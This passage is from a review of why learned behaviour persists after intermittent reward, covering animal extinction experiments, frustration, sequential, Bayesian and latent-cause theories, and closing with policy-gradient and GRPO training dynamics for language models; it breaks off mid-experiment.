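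Capaldi's answer is that memories do not have to stay active, because putting the rat back in the alley can remind it of what happened there last time. But this makes the theory's predictions about trial order less certain. If a rat can recall an outcome from three days ago, a rat trained on order B might start each day by recalling yesterday's failures, and then find food. Order B would then also reward running after failure. To predict a difference between the two orders, the theory needs a rule for when a rat recalls the previous day's last trial.

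Evidence from young rats does not settle the question. Eleven-day-old pups can use their memory of the last outcome across an eight-second gap, but they do not yet show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, which appears by about two weeks. They may be unable to anticipate frustration, as Amsel's theory would suggest, but their memories may also be too short-lived for the longer gaps in extinction experiments.

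### Does persistence transfer to new situations?

If animals learn to keep going when they anticipate frustration, they should also do so in other situations that frustrate them. Ross tested this in 1964. Hungry rats first ran for food, which they found either on every trial or on only some. Then, when thirsty, all the rats learned to run in a different apparatus, where they found water on every trial. When the water stopped, the rats that had found food on only some trials kept running longer than those that had found it on every trial.

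*Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?* (Rick, Donaire and colleagues, 2018) describes a variation in the same research in which rats climbed, rather than ran, for partial rewards. These rats later gave up running sooner. They seem to have learned a particular response to frustration that interfered with running. If partial reward simply made animals more determined, the rats that climbed should also have kept running for longer.

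Sequential theory could explain Ross's results if the memory of missing food resembles the memory of missing water. Brown and Wagner's findings are harder to explain by a memory of missing reward. Rats that had kept approaching food despite occasional shocks also persisted longer when the food stopped, and partial reward made rats more persistent when shocks began. Amsel therefore extended his theory to anything that disrupts behaviour. In the extended theory, an animal that continues despite a disruption and gets a reward becomes less sensitive to that disruption and perhaps to others.

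Some results require a still broader principle. Chen and Amsel gave rats unsignalled shocks in a separate procedure, lengthening the shocks from one second to five over several days. These rats later persisted longer in extinction than unshocked rats, although they had never been rewarded for running to food while being shocked. Amsel attributes this to habituation, which he treats as an active form of learning to continue. He may be right, but this explanation is far removed from the four stages that made the theory's original predictions so specific.

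Rick and colleagues looked for transfer between a runway and a running wheel. Rats given small amounts of food at intervals often run a lot in a wheel, even though running does not produce the food. One explanation is that the gaps between deliveries frustrate them.

In their first experiment, 16 rats ran down a runway for 50 trials. Half were rewarded on every trial and half on 50% of trials. All the rats then spent 30 one-hour sessions in a box with a wheel, where they got a pellet every minute. The partially rewarded rats tended to run more in the wheel, but the overall difference was not significant. They ran significantly more only in the twentieth session, which is weak evidence with so many sessions to compare.

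The second experiment reversed the order. Eight rats received a pellet every minute in the box with the wheel, and eight others got all 60 pellets at the start of each session. Both groups then learned to run down the runway for continuous reward, before seven sessions of extinction. Frustration theory predicted that the rats with spaced pellets would persist longer, but Rick and colleagues found no difference.

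Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest effect. The experiment also relied on the assumptions that waiting a minute for a pellet is frustrating and that wheel running becomes linked to this frustration. Rick and colleagues acknowledge that frustration may play little part in wheel running, in which case there was nothing to transfer. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a frustration account of wheel running than against the transfer that Ross found.

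### Persistence that stays with one signal

Persistence can transfer between situations, which creates a problem when one animal experiences both steady and intermittent reward. In experiments Amsel describes, rats always found food in a black alley and sometimes found it in a white one. When the food stopped in both, they persisted longer in both than rats that had always found food in either alley. His explanation is that frustration in the white alley was a cue for running, and that the same cue took control in the black alley.

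Rescorla's pigeons persisted more in response to one kind of signal than the other, even when the trials were mixed. Seitz and colleagues argue that this contradicts both theories. Under these theories, every extinction trial adds to the bird's frustration and its memory of failure, whichever signal comes next, so the bird should persist equally in response to both signals.

In their own pigeon experiment, the effect disappeared when the key was missing on unrewarded trials, but both theories predict the effect in that case too. The bird still sees the signal and gets no food, so on a later rewarded trial it can be frustrated or remember the failure.

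Amsel or Capaldi could reply that a bird learns to respond to a combination, such as a red signal and the memory of failure. A blue signal with the same memory would then be a weaker cue. This would explain Rescorla's result, but it would also predict less transfer between the black and white alleys. As stated, neither theory includes a rule for how different two signals must be before persistence stops spreading from one to the other.

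### A model with an expectation of no reward

*Affective–associative two-process theory* turns part of Amsel's idea into a computer model. Amsel focused mainly on whether an animal keeps going and how vigorously, rather than on which response it chooses.

The model calculates two estimates for each signal. One represents the size of the reward and does not fall when rewards are missing, while the other rises with each omission. The model uses these estimates to calculate an expectation of reward and an expectation of omission, and each suppresses the other. Without this suppression, a signal that is followed by reward half the time would produce both expectations about equally, and neither could reliably guide a choice.

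The signal can then affect the response through a direct link, which strengthens when a reward comes unexpectedly and weakens when one is unexpectedly omitted. The signal also evokes an expectation, which has its own link to the response.

Persistence comes from a race between two kinds of learning during extinction. The model learns that reward will not arrive, and it unlearns the link between expecting no reward and responding. But it can unlearn that link only while omissions still surprise it. In a simplified version, let *O* be the expectation of omission and *W* the strength of the link from that expectation to the response. On each unrewarded trial,

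O ← O + β(1 − O)

W ← W − 0.06 × (1 − O) × W

with both updates using the old value of *O*. After 50% reward, *O* starts at 0.5. If β is 0.2, the model soon expects every omission, and *W* never falls below about 86% of its starting value. If β is 0.03, omissions remain surprising for much longer and *W* eventually falls to about 37%. The full model likewise reproduced the greater persistence of Kruse and Overmier's half-rewarded rats only when it learned to expect omissions faster than it changed the links from expectations to responses.

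With only its direct links left, the model persisted longer after continuous reward than after intermittent reward, as simple value learning predicts. With only the links through expectations, it did poorly in training because it formed wrong associations early on that the direct links would normally have corrected.

The complete model showed only a small reversed effect in Svartdal's task. Midway through extinction, it responded correctly on 64% of trials with the colour that had been rewarded 80% of the time, and on 58% with the colour that had been rewarded 40% of the time. But when its designers expressed performance as a proportion of the level before extinction, on a logarithmic scale, the reversal disappeared in both the model and Svartdal's data. The apparent greater persistence after frequent reward may therefore have mostly reflected better performance before extinction began.

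The model makes two predictions that could distinguish it from other explanations. If Svartdal's experiment used a different correct response for each colour, people should tend to persist longer with the colour that was rewarded less often, although the gap between 80% and 40% may be too small to show this clearly. If the delay between signal and response were short enough, the usual effect should disappear, because the expectation of omission would have no time to build up. The simulations did not compare different orders of reward and failure, so they do not show whether such a learner would also produce the order effects that Capaldi's theory predicts.

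## Do learners persist because they cannot tell that reward has stopped?

A learner may also persist after rewards stop because it has not yet noticed the change. According to the discrimination hypothesis, intermittent reward makes behaviour last because it makes extinction hard to tell apart from training. One empty trial is unusual for an animal that found food on every trial, but nine in a row are routine for an animal that found food on one trial in ten. Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, traces the hypothesis to the 1945 article in which Mowrer and Jones described their lever-pressing rats.

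### How much does each failure tell the learner?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the hypothesis exact. Suppose a learner knows that each trial has paid with probability *p*, and wants to know whether reward has now ended for good. If it has ended, an unrewarded trial is certain. If it has not, an unrewarded trial has probability 1 − *p*. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that reward has ended by

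1 / (1 − p)

The table shows how many failures in a row take a learner from even odds that reward has stopped to odds of at least 100 to 1. The last column is that number multiplied by *p*, which gives the number of rewards the learner would have expected over those trials.

| p | Odds multiply by | Failures needed | Expected rewards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 4 | 2.8 |
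| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 44 | 4.4 |

Persistence keeps growing as rewards become rarer, which learning rates tuned to noise could not explain. After the wins stopped on James and colleagues' slot machine, players who had won 30% of their bets placed two to four times as many further bets as players who had won 70%. The table gives 13 failures for the 30% rate and 4 for the 70% rate, a ratio of about three, which is within that range.

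If *p* were exactly 1, a single failure would show that reward had stopped. But no learner can know that *p* is 1. A learner that began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, and has seen 50 rewards in 50 trials, should still put the chance that the next trial fails at 1 in 52, even if reward continues. One failure therefore multiplies the odds that reward has stopped by 52, and a second takes them well past 100.

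Longer starting odds against a change increase the number of failures needed, but intermittent reward still delays the conclusion that reward has stopped. A learner that begins at 1,000 to 1 against any change needs 5 failures at *p* = 0.9, 17 at *p* = 0.5 and 110 at *p* = 0.1 to reach the same confidence.

This arithmetic assumes that the learner knows the value of *p* and the trial on which a change might have happened, but an animal has to work out both. Gallistel's calculation treats both as unknown. It compares two descriptions of everything the animal has seen so far. One has a single probability of reward throughout, while the other has a probability before the change, a probability after it and the time of the change. The second description can always fit the record at least as well, since any random sequence contains lucky and unlucky stretches, so the calculation has to penalise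 it for its flexibility. Bayes' rule does this automatically, because the more flexible description spreads its probability over many more possible histories. Gallistel also lets the prior odds of a change grow with the length of the record, because a longer record allows more time for one to happen.

Gallistel ran this calculation for schedules with up to 12 trials per reward. The number of unrewarded trials needed to make a change more likely than not rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward. However, the calculation starts at the last reward, which the animal cannot recognise as the last. He acknowledges that a learner with even prior odds of a change would have raised many false alarms during training.

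### Counting missed rewards

In the table above, the number of failures needed varies more than twentyfold, but the number of expected rewards missed varies much less and levels off at about 4.6 at low values of *p*. In 2000, Gallistel and John Gibbon based their rate estimation theory on this count of missed rewards. They proposed that animals measure how often reward arrives per unit of time and compare rates, rather than building up associations trial by trial.

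Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, uses the theory as the main example of the view that animals learn the structure of events around them and then calculate from it. To decide whether a cue is worth responding to, the animal compares the rate of reward during the cue with the background rate. In a worked example by the psychologist Gottlieb, the rates are one reward every 30 seconds and one every 900 seconds, so the ratio is 30, and the animal responds if that exceeds its threshold. To decide whether reward has stopped, it compares the time it has now spent with the cue without reward to the time it used to wait for one:

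expected rewards missed = time with the cue since the last reward × former rate of reward

Suppose a tone lasts 10 seconds and an animal gives up after missing 50 expected rewards. If every tone used to bring food, the rate was one reward per 10 seconds of tone, so the animal gives up after 500 seconds, or 50 tones. If half the tones brought food, the rate was one reward per 20 seconds, so it gives up after 1,000 seconds, or 100 tones.

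The best evidence comes from pigeons that learned to peck a key whose light signalled food. Gallistel shows that as the number of trials per reward increased from one to ten, the birds took proportionally more trials to stop pecking but missed about the same number of expected rewards. The gap between trials, which strongly affects how fast pigeons learn to peck, did not affect how fast they stopped.

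The number of expected pellets missed was not constant in Mowrer and Jones's rats. They missed about twice as many after being rewarded for every press as after being rewarded for every fourth press. This suggests that animals persist *less* after intermittent reward, measured in missed rewards, than rate estimation theory predicts.

A bigger difficulty is that the pigeons missed about 50 expected rewards before their rate of pecking halved. For a bird on 50% reward, that means about 100 failures in a row, each of which should double the odds that food has ended. By then the odds would be about 10³⁰ to 1. No plausible prior belief would justify still being in doubt at that point, and Gallistel agrees that his derivation does not explain why so many missed rewards are necessary.

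His answer is that animals keep responding after they have noticed that reward has stopped. In an unpublished experiment with A. M. Daniel and G. P. Shumyatsky, a lever came out beside a food hopper ten seconds before each pellet. Mice began pressing the lever, although pressing did not release the pellet, and poking their heads into the hopper. When the pellets stopped, the poking ended early and abruptly, at roughly the point where a change detector should have registered the change. The pressing continued for far longer. Both lasted longer after intermittent reward, but the difference was much larger for pressing.

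Gallistel suggests that mice visit the hopper to collect food, which is pointless once food is unlikely, whereas pressing the lever is like checking a place where food has turned up before. Checking can be worthwhile even when the animal knows that food has stopped, because it may start again. The records would look the same if pressing were a habit, or if the value the mice had learned for the lever declined slowly. Whichever explanation is right, the mice had shown clear signs of detecting the change while they were still pressing, so a failure to notice it cannot account for all of their persistence.

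### What happens when the rates are equal

In most experiments, animals on intermittent reward receive fewer rewards per trial and per minute. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the length of the cue. A 10-second tone with food on a third of trials and a 30-second tone with food on every trial both bring one pellet per 30 seconds of tone. Rate estimation theory predicts that responding to the two tones should fade at the same speed, measured in time. If animals count trials, responding to the 10-second tone should last for more trials.

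*A partial reinforcement extinction effect despite equal rates of reinforcement* (Haselgrove, Aydin and Pearce, 2004) reports four experiments of this kind with rats. The continuously rewarded rats got food on every trial and the others on half of the trials, but both got food at the same rate during the cue. The intermittently rewarded rats were still slower to stop responding. Chan and Harris later found the same with the 10-second and 30-second cues.

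In 2014 Bouton, Woods and Todd again matched the expected time to reward during training, and again found the effect. In a second experiment, they arranged extinction so that time with the cue and number of trials no longer rose together. When they plotted responding against the number of expected rewards missed, the intermittently rewarded rats still persisted longer if that number was calculated from time, but not if it was calculated from trials. The rats seem to have tracked missed rewards much as Gallistel and Gibbon describe, but by trials rather than time.

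Changing the size of each reward also changes the rate. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, trained rats with one cue that brought one pellet per trial and another that brought two. On a rate account, the richer cue should lose its effect sooner, because the rat misses pellets twice as fast. The two cues did not differ reliably in extinction. In the same experiments, rats did show the usual effect, responding longer in extinction to a cue that had brought food on half of the trials than to one that had brought food on all of them.

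These results count against the version of the discrimination hypothesis based on time, but not against the odds calculation. Whether the reward is one pellet or two, *p* is 1 on every trial, so an unrewarded trial is equally informative. Harris and colleagues' remaining experiments pose more of a problem for the odds calculation. In these, the researchers trained rats with a stimulus A on some trials and with A together with a second stimulus, X, on others.

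| Food after A | Food after A and X together | Slower extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | Some trials | A and X together |
| Some trials | Every trial | No difference |

If persistence depended only on how often each signal had been followed by food, rats should have kept responding longer to the intermittently rewarded signal in both rows. Harris and colleagues propose that rats associate what they learn from unrewarded trials with whichever stimulus distinguishes those trials. In the top row that stimulus is X, so only responding to the combination becomes more persistent. In the bottom row it is A, which is also part of the combination, so the persistence carries over to the combination.

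Learners therefore learn about the unrewarded trials themselves, which is closer to Capaldi's idea that they remember failure than to the idea that they calculate odds. Harris also reported in 2024 that the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials affects later extinction, whereas the odds calculation uses only their proportion.

Harris, Seet and Kwok (2020), in *The Partial-Reinforcement Extinction Effect Does Not Result from Reduced Sensitivity to Non-Reinforcement*, trained rats with two cues, one always followed by food and the other only sometimes. They then extinguished both cues by presenting them together without food, and tested each cue alone. Responding had still faded more slowly to the intermittently rewarded cue. Because food was omitted for both cues at the same time, a single conclusion that it had stopped should have lowered responding to both.

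Trials seem to matter for extinction but not for responding while rewards continue. According to *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, rats respond about equally during cues with the same rate of reward, whatever the share of trials that end in reward. Harris argues that trials matter in extinction because an animal can tell that food has failed to come only when the trial ends. This partly answers one of Gallistel's main objections to association theories, which is that when food arrives at random moments, its absence does not happen at any particular moment, so a theory that weakens an association at each "non-reward" has to assume one. The end of a tone is a real event that could mark that moment, but a variable-interval schedule has no similar event separating one lever press from the next.

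Results from mice do not fit this explanation. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments in which cues either lasted 10 seconds on average and brought food half the time, or lasted 20 seconds on average and brought it every time. Once the food stopped, responding to both kinds of cue faded with no detectable difference in speed. Yet the mice had clearly learned which cue was more reliable, because they checked the hopper more just after the end of a cue that had always brought food. The evidence that extinction was equally fast is weak, since the data favoured no difference by a factor of only two or three.

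*No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports another negative result, for fear, in the same laboratory strain. Other experiments, which did not equate rates of reinforcement, have found the usual effect in mice that ran down an alley for food or froze at a signal for shock. Species therefore does not explain the negative results, and nobody has yet identified which part of the procedure matters.

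### One situation or two?

Besides deciding whether reward has stopped, the learner has to decide what to do with what it learned before. A commuter who finds no bus on a Sunday usually learns that Sunday is different, not that buses have become rarer, and on Monday she goes to the stop as before. A single running estimate of value cannot work like this, because every missing bus on Sunday would lower the same estimate that is used on Monday.

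In 2007 David Redish and colleagues described a model learner that can tell that reward has stopped. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (Cochran and Cisler, 2019) describes this learner as updating the value of a cue while also working out which situation, or state, it is in, with separate values for each state. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) adds that the learner can use the time since the last reward to tell the states apart, and that it then shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Long gaps were normal in training on intermittent reward, so a long gap in extinction still looks like training.

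In 2006, Courville, Daw and Touretzky put the underlying argument in Bayesian terms, treating surprise as the sign that the world has changed. In 2010, Gershman, Blei and Niv extended it to a learner that does not know how many hidden situations, or "latent causes", there are. The learner groups similar trials under one cause and can create a new one when no existing cause predicts what it sees.

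A later version in Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, has an explicit rule for what to believe before the outcome of a trial is known:

weight of an old cause = sum of 1 / (time since each trial it produced)

weight of a new cause = α

The learner divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability. A cause that has produced many recent trials is likely to produce the next one, and the constant α sets how readily the learner considers a new cause. The learner then multiplies each probability by how well that cause predicts the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

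A simplified calculation shows how this affects extinction. Suppose a rat has had 20 evenly spaced trials, all from one cause, and α is 0.1. After continuous reward, the rat estimates a 95% chance that this cause will produce food, which allows for the occasional mishap. After intermittent reward, it estimates 50%. Its estimate for a new cause also starts at 50%, then changes with experience. The table shows the probability that the latest unrewarded trial came from a new cause.

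| Unrewarded trials so far | After continuous reward | After intermittent reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 53% | 4% |
| 3 | 81% | 4% |

A rat that was rewarded every time soon concludes that it is somewhere new, where there is no food. A rat that was rewarded only some of the time keeps responding, because a run of unrewarded attempts could still happen in the old situation.

Missing rewards also affect the two rats' memories differently. Berwian and colleagues explain that such a learner updates the value stored under each cause in proportion to its belief that the cause is active. If it gives the old cause a probability of 0.8 and its learning rate is 0.1, a missing reward reduces the old value by 8%. Once the probability is close to zero, the old value barely changes. The rat with continuous reward therefore stops quickly and keeps its memory of food nearly intact, while the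 rat with intermittent reward stops slowly because its memory is gradually weakening.

Cochran and Cisler built a model on the same principle that is easier to fit to data. It runs several copies of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, one for each state, and judges a state by the size of its prediction error, *E*, relative to the usual spread of errors, σ. When there is only one state, each trial adds

E² / (2σ²) − δ

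to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Here δ is a fixed allowance for ordinary error, and the model creates a new state once the total passes a threshold. After continuous reward, *E* for a missing reward is −1, and σ might be 0.2, so the first term is 12.5. After reward on half of the trials, *E* is −0.5 and σ is 0.5, and the first term is only 0.5. If δ is 0.6, the missing reward adds 11.9 to the total in the first case and nothing in the second.

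They tested the model on a result that the original discrimination hypothesis has trouble explaining. In 1962 Jenkins gave animals intermittent reward, then a block of continuous reward, then extinction. These animals still persisted longer than animals that had never gone unrewarded before extinction. Both groups went straight from reward on every trial to none, so the change should have been equally obvious to both. Rashotte and Surridge's rats had also stayed persistent after a block of rewarded trials. Frustration theory and sequential theory can explain these results, because a run of success does not erase what the animal learned about carrying on after failure.

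Cochran and Cisler's model reproduces Jenkins's result, though with a smaller difference than when extinction follows directly. Redish's model also reproduces it. Two models from Gershman's group and a model without latent states reproduced neither this result nor the ordinary effect. But the comparison used only one set of parameters for each model, and the simplified calculation above shows that a latent-cause learner can produce the ordinary effect, so the failures may be due more to the parameters than to the idea of latent causes. The test was also not very demanding, since the models had to match only the direction of the difference. None of them includes the order of rewards and failures, which matters in Capaldi's experiments.

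### Why extinguished behaviour comes back

The main argument for separate memories comes from what happens after extinction. Behaviour that has disappeared can return without any new training, in at least three ways:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns with time. Quirk tested groups of rats at delays of up to 14 days after the extinction of a fear. Fear increased with the delay, although the rats had spent it in their home cages.
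- In renewal, it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned, after extinction somewhere else.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal meets the food or the shock by itself, without the cue.

Actions learned for reward also recover after extinction, as fears do, and *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) connects this with relapse. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce any of this recovery, because extinction takes *V* to zero, leaving nothing to recover.

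If a learner infers latent causes, each case is a change in its belief about which cause is active. The original place and an unexpected shock are both evidence for the original cause. Time also matters, because the 2017 theory weights each past trial by the inverse of its age. Suppose training and extinction had equal numbers of trials, a day apart, and there is no third cause. An hour after extinction, the extinction trials are 1 hour old and the training trials 25 hours old, so the learner favours the extinction cause by 25 to 1, or 96%. After 30 days the trials are 720 and 744 hours old, and the probability of the extinction cause has dropped to 51%. The learner now considers it almost equally likely that the old danger, or the old food, is back.

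Other explanations do not involve latent causes. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* simulates Quirk's results with a model in which extinction builds up inhibition that then decays. Gallistel thinks the animal remembers both the rewarded and the unrewarded periods, without confusing them, and returns to check whether reward has resumed. An animal that abandoned a food source at the first bad spell would never find out that the food had returned. He expects the checks to become rarer in proportion to the time since the last reward, and to start at a higher rate if rewards used to be frequent, which would account for some of the evidence for behavioural momentum. He knew of no published data that tested the first prediction.

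Forgetting may still play a part. Spontaneous recovery suggests that the memory of going unrewarded weakens with time, and if persistence after intermittent reward depends on the same kind of memory, it should weaken too. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports that this happens when there is a gap between training and extinction. A pure odds calculation would not predict this unless the gap also made the animal's memory of how often it was rewarded less precise. A model in which animals infer latent causes might predict it, because a long gap makes a new cause more plausible for every animal, whatever its schedule.

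### Taking the reward away gradually

If abrupt extinction leaves the old memory intact by creating a new one, a gradual change should weaken the old memory, because the learner would keep assigning the trials to the original cause and each unrewarded trial would reduce the original value. Gershman and his colleagues tested this in 2013 in experiments on fear in rats, where the outcome is a shock instead of food.

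All the rats first heard a 20-second tone three times, each time with a brief shock to the feet at the end. The next day they heard 24 more tones, in one of three arrangements:

| Group | Tones with a shock | Tones without shock between the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 1, 2, 3, then 4 |
| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 4, 3, 2, then 1 |

None of the rats received shocks with the last nine tones. The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, but the nine safe tones continued a trend towards fewer shocks only for the gradual group. In the first experiment, with 16 standard, 16 gradual and 15 reverse rats, the experimenters tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In the second, with 8 standard, 12 gradual and 12 reverse rats, they gave two shocks without a tone on the day after extinction and tested for reinstatement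 the next day. They measured fear as the share of the tone that a rat spent frozen.

| Group | End of extinction, experiment 1 | 30 days later | End of extinction, experiment 2 | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Gradual reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reinstatement result is more convincing than the spontaneous recovery result. Two shocks brought fear back strongly in the standard and reverse groups but hardly at all in the gradual group. The standard group's increase is exaggerated because it had ended extinction with less fear than the others, but the gradual group also showed much less fear than both other groups in the final test. The gradual group froze less before the tone began, too, so part of the reduction was in fear of the box. Spontaneous recovery was slight in every group. The differences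 between groups were statistically significant, but fear in the standard group rose by only four points in a month.

At first, gradual extinction worked less well than the standard, abrupt procedure. In the first experiment, the rats that had received shocks during extinction were more afraid the following day than the standard group.

Related experiments have had mixed results. Bouton and colleagues found that thinning out food over several sessions slowed later relearning, as the theory predicts. But when Kehoe and White gradually weakened the outcome for rabbits, their responses still recovered spontaneously. Gershman and colleagues suggest that animals may experience even a gradual weakening of the outcome as a sudden change, though nobody had tested this.

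The question matters for exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear in safe conditions. Berwian and colleagues describe an influential approach that tries to maximise the difference between the expected harm and the actual outcome, so that the person forms a strong new memory of safety. In a latent-cause model, a large surprise prompts the learner to infer a new cause, which brings quick relief but a risk of relapse. Smaller surprises would work more slowly but would change the old memory. Berwian and colleagues present their proposals as hypotheses to test in the laboratory and clinic, not as advice for therapists.

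The theory also predicts that if an animal persists after intermittent reward because it assigns training and extinction to the same cause, its behaviour should be less likely to return once it has stopped. Gershman and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it in their experiments. A fair test would have to bring the intermittently and continuously rewarded groups to the same low level of responding before the delay. It would also have to account for the possibility that intermittent reward produced a weaker expectation of reward during training, leaving less to recover.

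## What does a policy-gradient learner do when rewards are rare, stop or are random?

The learners in the theories so far keep some record of past rewards, such as an estimated value, a memory of failure or a belief about which situation they are in, but the simplest policy-gradient learner keeps only its probabilities of acting. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

### The average update

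Suppose a learner can either press a lever or groom, and presses with probability π. A single parameter θ sets that probability:

π = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

When θ is 0, π is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 when θ is 2.2 and to 0.99 when θ is 4.6. The policy-gradient rule multiplies the step size η by the advantage and by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. For this learner, that direction is 1 − π after a press and −π after grooming. With reward *r* and baseline *k*, the changes are

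after a press: θ changes by η(r − k)(1 − π)

after grooming: θ changes by −η(r − k)π

If pressing brings R₁ on average and grooming brings R₂, we can weight each change by how often it happens:

average change = ηπ(1 − π)(R₁ − k) − ηπ(1 − π)(R₂ − k) = ηπ(1 − π)(R₁ − R₂)

On average, the baseline cancels out and the learner moves towards the action with the higher average reward. Its speed depends on the difference in average reward and on π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when π is 0.99 or 0.01. A learner that almost always chooses the same action therefore changes slowly in either direction.

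For rewards of 1 or 0, R₁ − R₂ is the same gap that distinguished the four meanings of "random reward". This gap is zero both when reward is non-contingent and after reward has stopped, so the average update is zero in both cases.

### Rare rewards

If a press gives a reward of 1 with probability *p* and grooming gives none, the average update is proportional to *p*. Rare reward therefore slows learning without changing which action the learner comes to prefer. The table shows roughly how long the learner takes to go from pressing 10% of the time to 90%, with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline.

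| Chance that a press pays | Trials | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Every press | 270 | 130 |
| One in four | 1,070 | 130 |
| One in ten | 2,700 | 130 |

Without a baseline, only a rewarded press changes θ, so the number of rewards is always the same. This is the old rule from the conditioning literature, but Burke and colleagues' mice did not follow it.

Making a reward rarer can change which action the learner prefers if the alternative is also rewarded. If grooming always brought a reward of 0.2, the learner would still come to prefer a lever that gave a reward of 1 on one press in four, though the lever's average reward would be only 0.05 higher. It would give up a lever that gave the same reward on one press in ten.

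### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO, the method that scores each response against others to the same prompt, has a further problem with rare reward. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the share of groups that do have an effect. For groups of eight, in which each response earns the reward with probability *p*, it is

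1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that a response earns the reward | Groups that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also learns from only 8% of its groups. The probability of reward, *p*, depends on both the model's skill and the reward schedule. If a model answers correctly half the time and the verifier rewards only one correct answer in ten, *p* is 0.05 and about 34% of groups give a signal.

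*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes this obstacle in training an open model on business tasks, where a small group of attempts may contain no success. A common remedy is to discard groups in which all responses receive the same reward, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). This keeps those groups from taking up space in a batch and diluting the update, but it doesn't make success more common. At a success rate of 1%, a run that replaced every discarded group would need to sample about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, for each group it kept.

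Larger groups are more likely to include a success. With 64 responses instead of eight, 47% of groups would give a signal at a 1% success rate, though each prompt takes eight times as much computation. Developers can also make success more common by choosing easier prompts or by first training the model on worked examples.

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single success among eight responses has an advantage of 2.65, and each failure has −0.38. Dr. GRPO drops the division, which reduces the advantage of that success to 0.875. So the variants differ in both how often and how much they learn from rare successes.

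Even when successes are common, one particular way of succeeding may be rare. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct but only 2% use an unusual method that also works. Plyusov and colleagues' formula gives the chance that a group produces an update without containing that method:

| Group size | Update that misses the rare method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 128 | 8% |

Groups of two answers often produce no update. Groups of eight nearly always produce one but seldom include the rare method, and without it the update tends to move probability towards the correct answers that did appear. Groups of 128 usually include the rare method. In a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of that probability ended up on a small subset of the correct actions.

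Plyusov and colleagues propose multiplying a group's advantages by

(1 − share of correct responses)^γ

With γ = 1, a group with seven successes in eight attempts has a weight of 0.125, and a group with one success has a weight of 0.875. When this weighting was used to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with groups of eight, the average share of mathematics problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3% under GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% under DAPO. The weighting preserves variety when the model already succeeds often, but it cannot help with a group that contains no success.

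### When the reward stops

If neither action is rewarded any longer, R₁ − R₂ is zero and so is the average update. Under GRPO, a group of eight samples that all receive zero reward produces no reward-driven update at all. A policy-gradient learner that pressed 99% of the time before rewards stopped therefore keeps pressing 99% of the time, on average, no matter how long it goes without reward.

A value learner behaves differently. Suppose its probability of pressing depends on the estimated value *V* of a press, through θ = V / 0.2. After continuous reward, *V* is 1 and it presses 99% of the time. If each unrewarded press then lowers *V* by 10% of its current value, it presses 85% of the time after ten such presses and 65% after twenty. It ends up pressing and grooming equally often, because it estimates that both are worth nothing.

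A baseline does little to reduce the policy-gradient learner's pressing when rewards stop. If the baseline is a running average of reward, it is still close to 1 when the reward first disappears, so an unrewarded press has an advantage of about −1, which makes pressing less likely. But grooming has the same negative advantage, which makes pressing *more* likely, and the two effects cancel on average. Even if the learner happened only to press while the baseline fell by a tenth per trial, a step size of 0.1 would lower its probability of pressing only from 0.9900 to about 0.9899.

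Something else has to lower the behaviour, such as a reward for the alternative, which would make R₂ higher than R₁, or a penalty for acting. If pressing carries a penalty *c* and grooming carries none, the average update is −ηcπ(1 − π), which is negative but very small when the learner is nearly certain to press.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows how much a penalty can change behaviour when reward no longer depends on that behaviour. In the experiment, pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a two-turn text game, choosing A or B each turn. Schulz had already trained the model to answer B, then A. For one copy in each pair, that answer earned a reward 90% of the time and any other answer 10% of the time. The other copy got the same rewards at the same moments whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 whenever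 they started with B.

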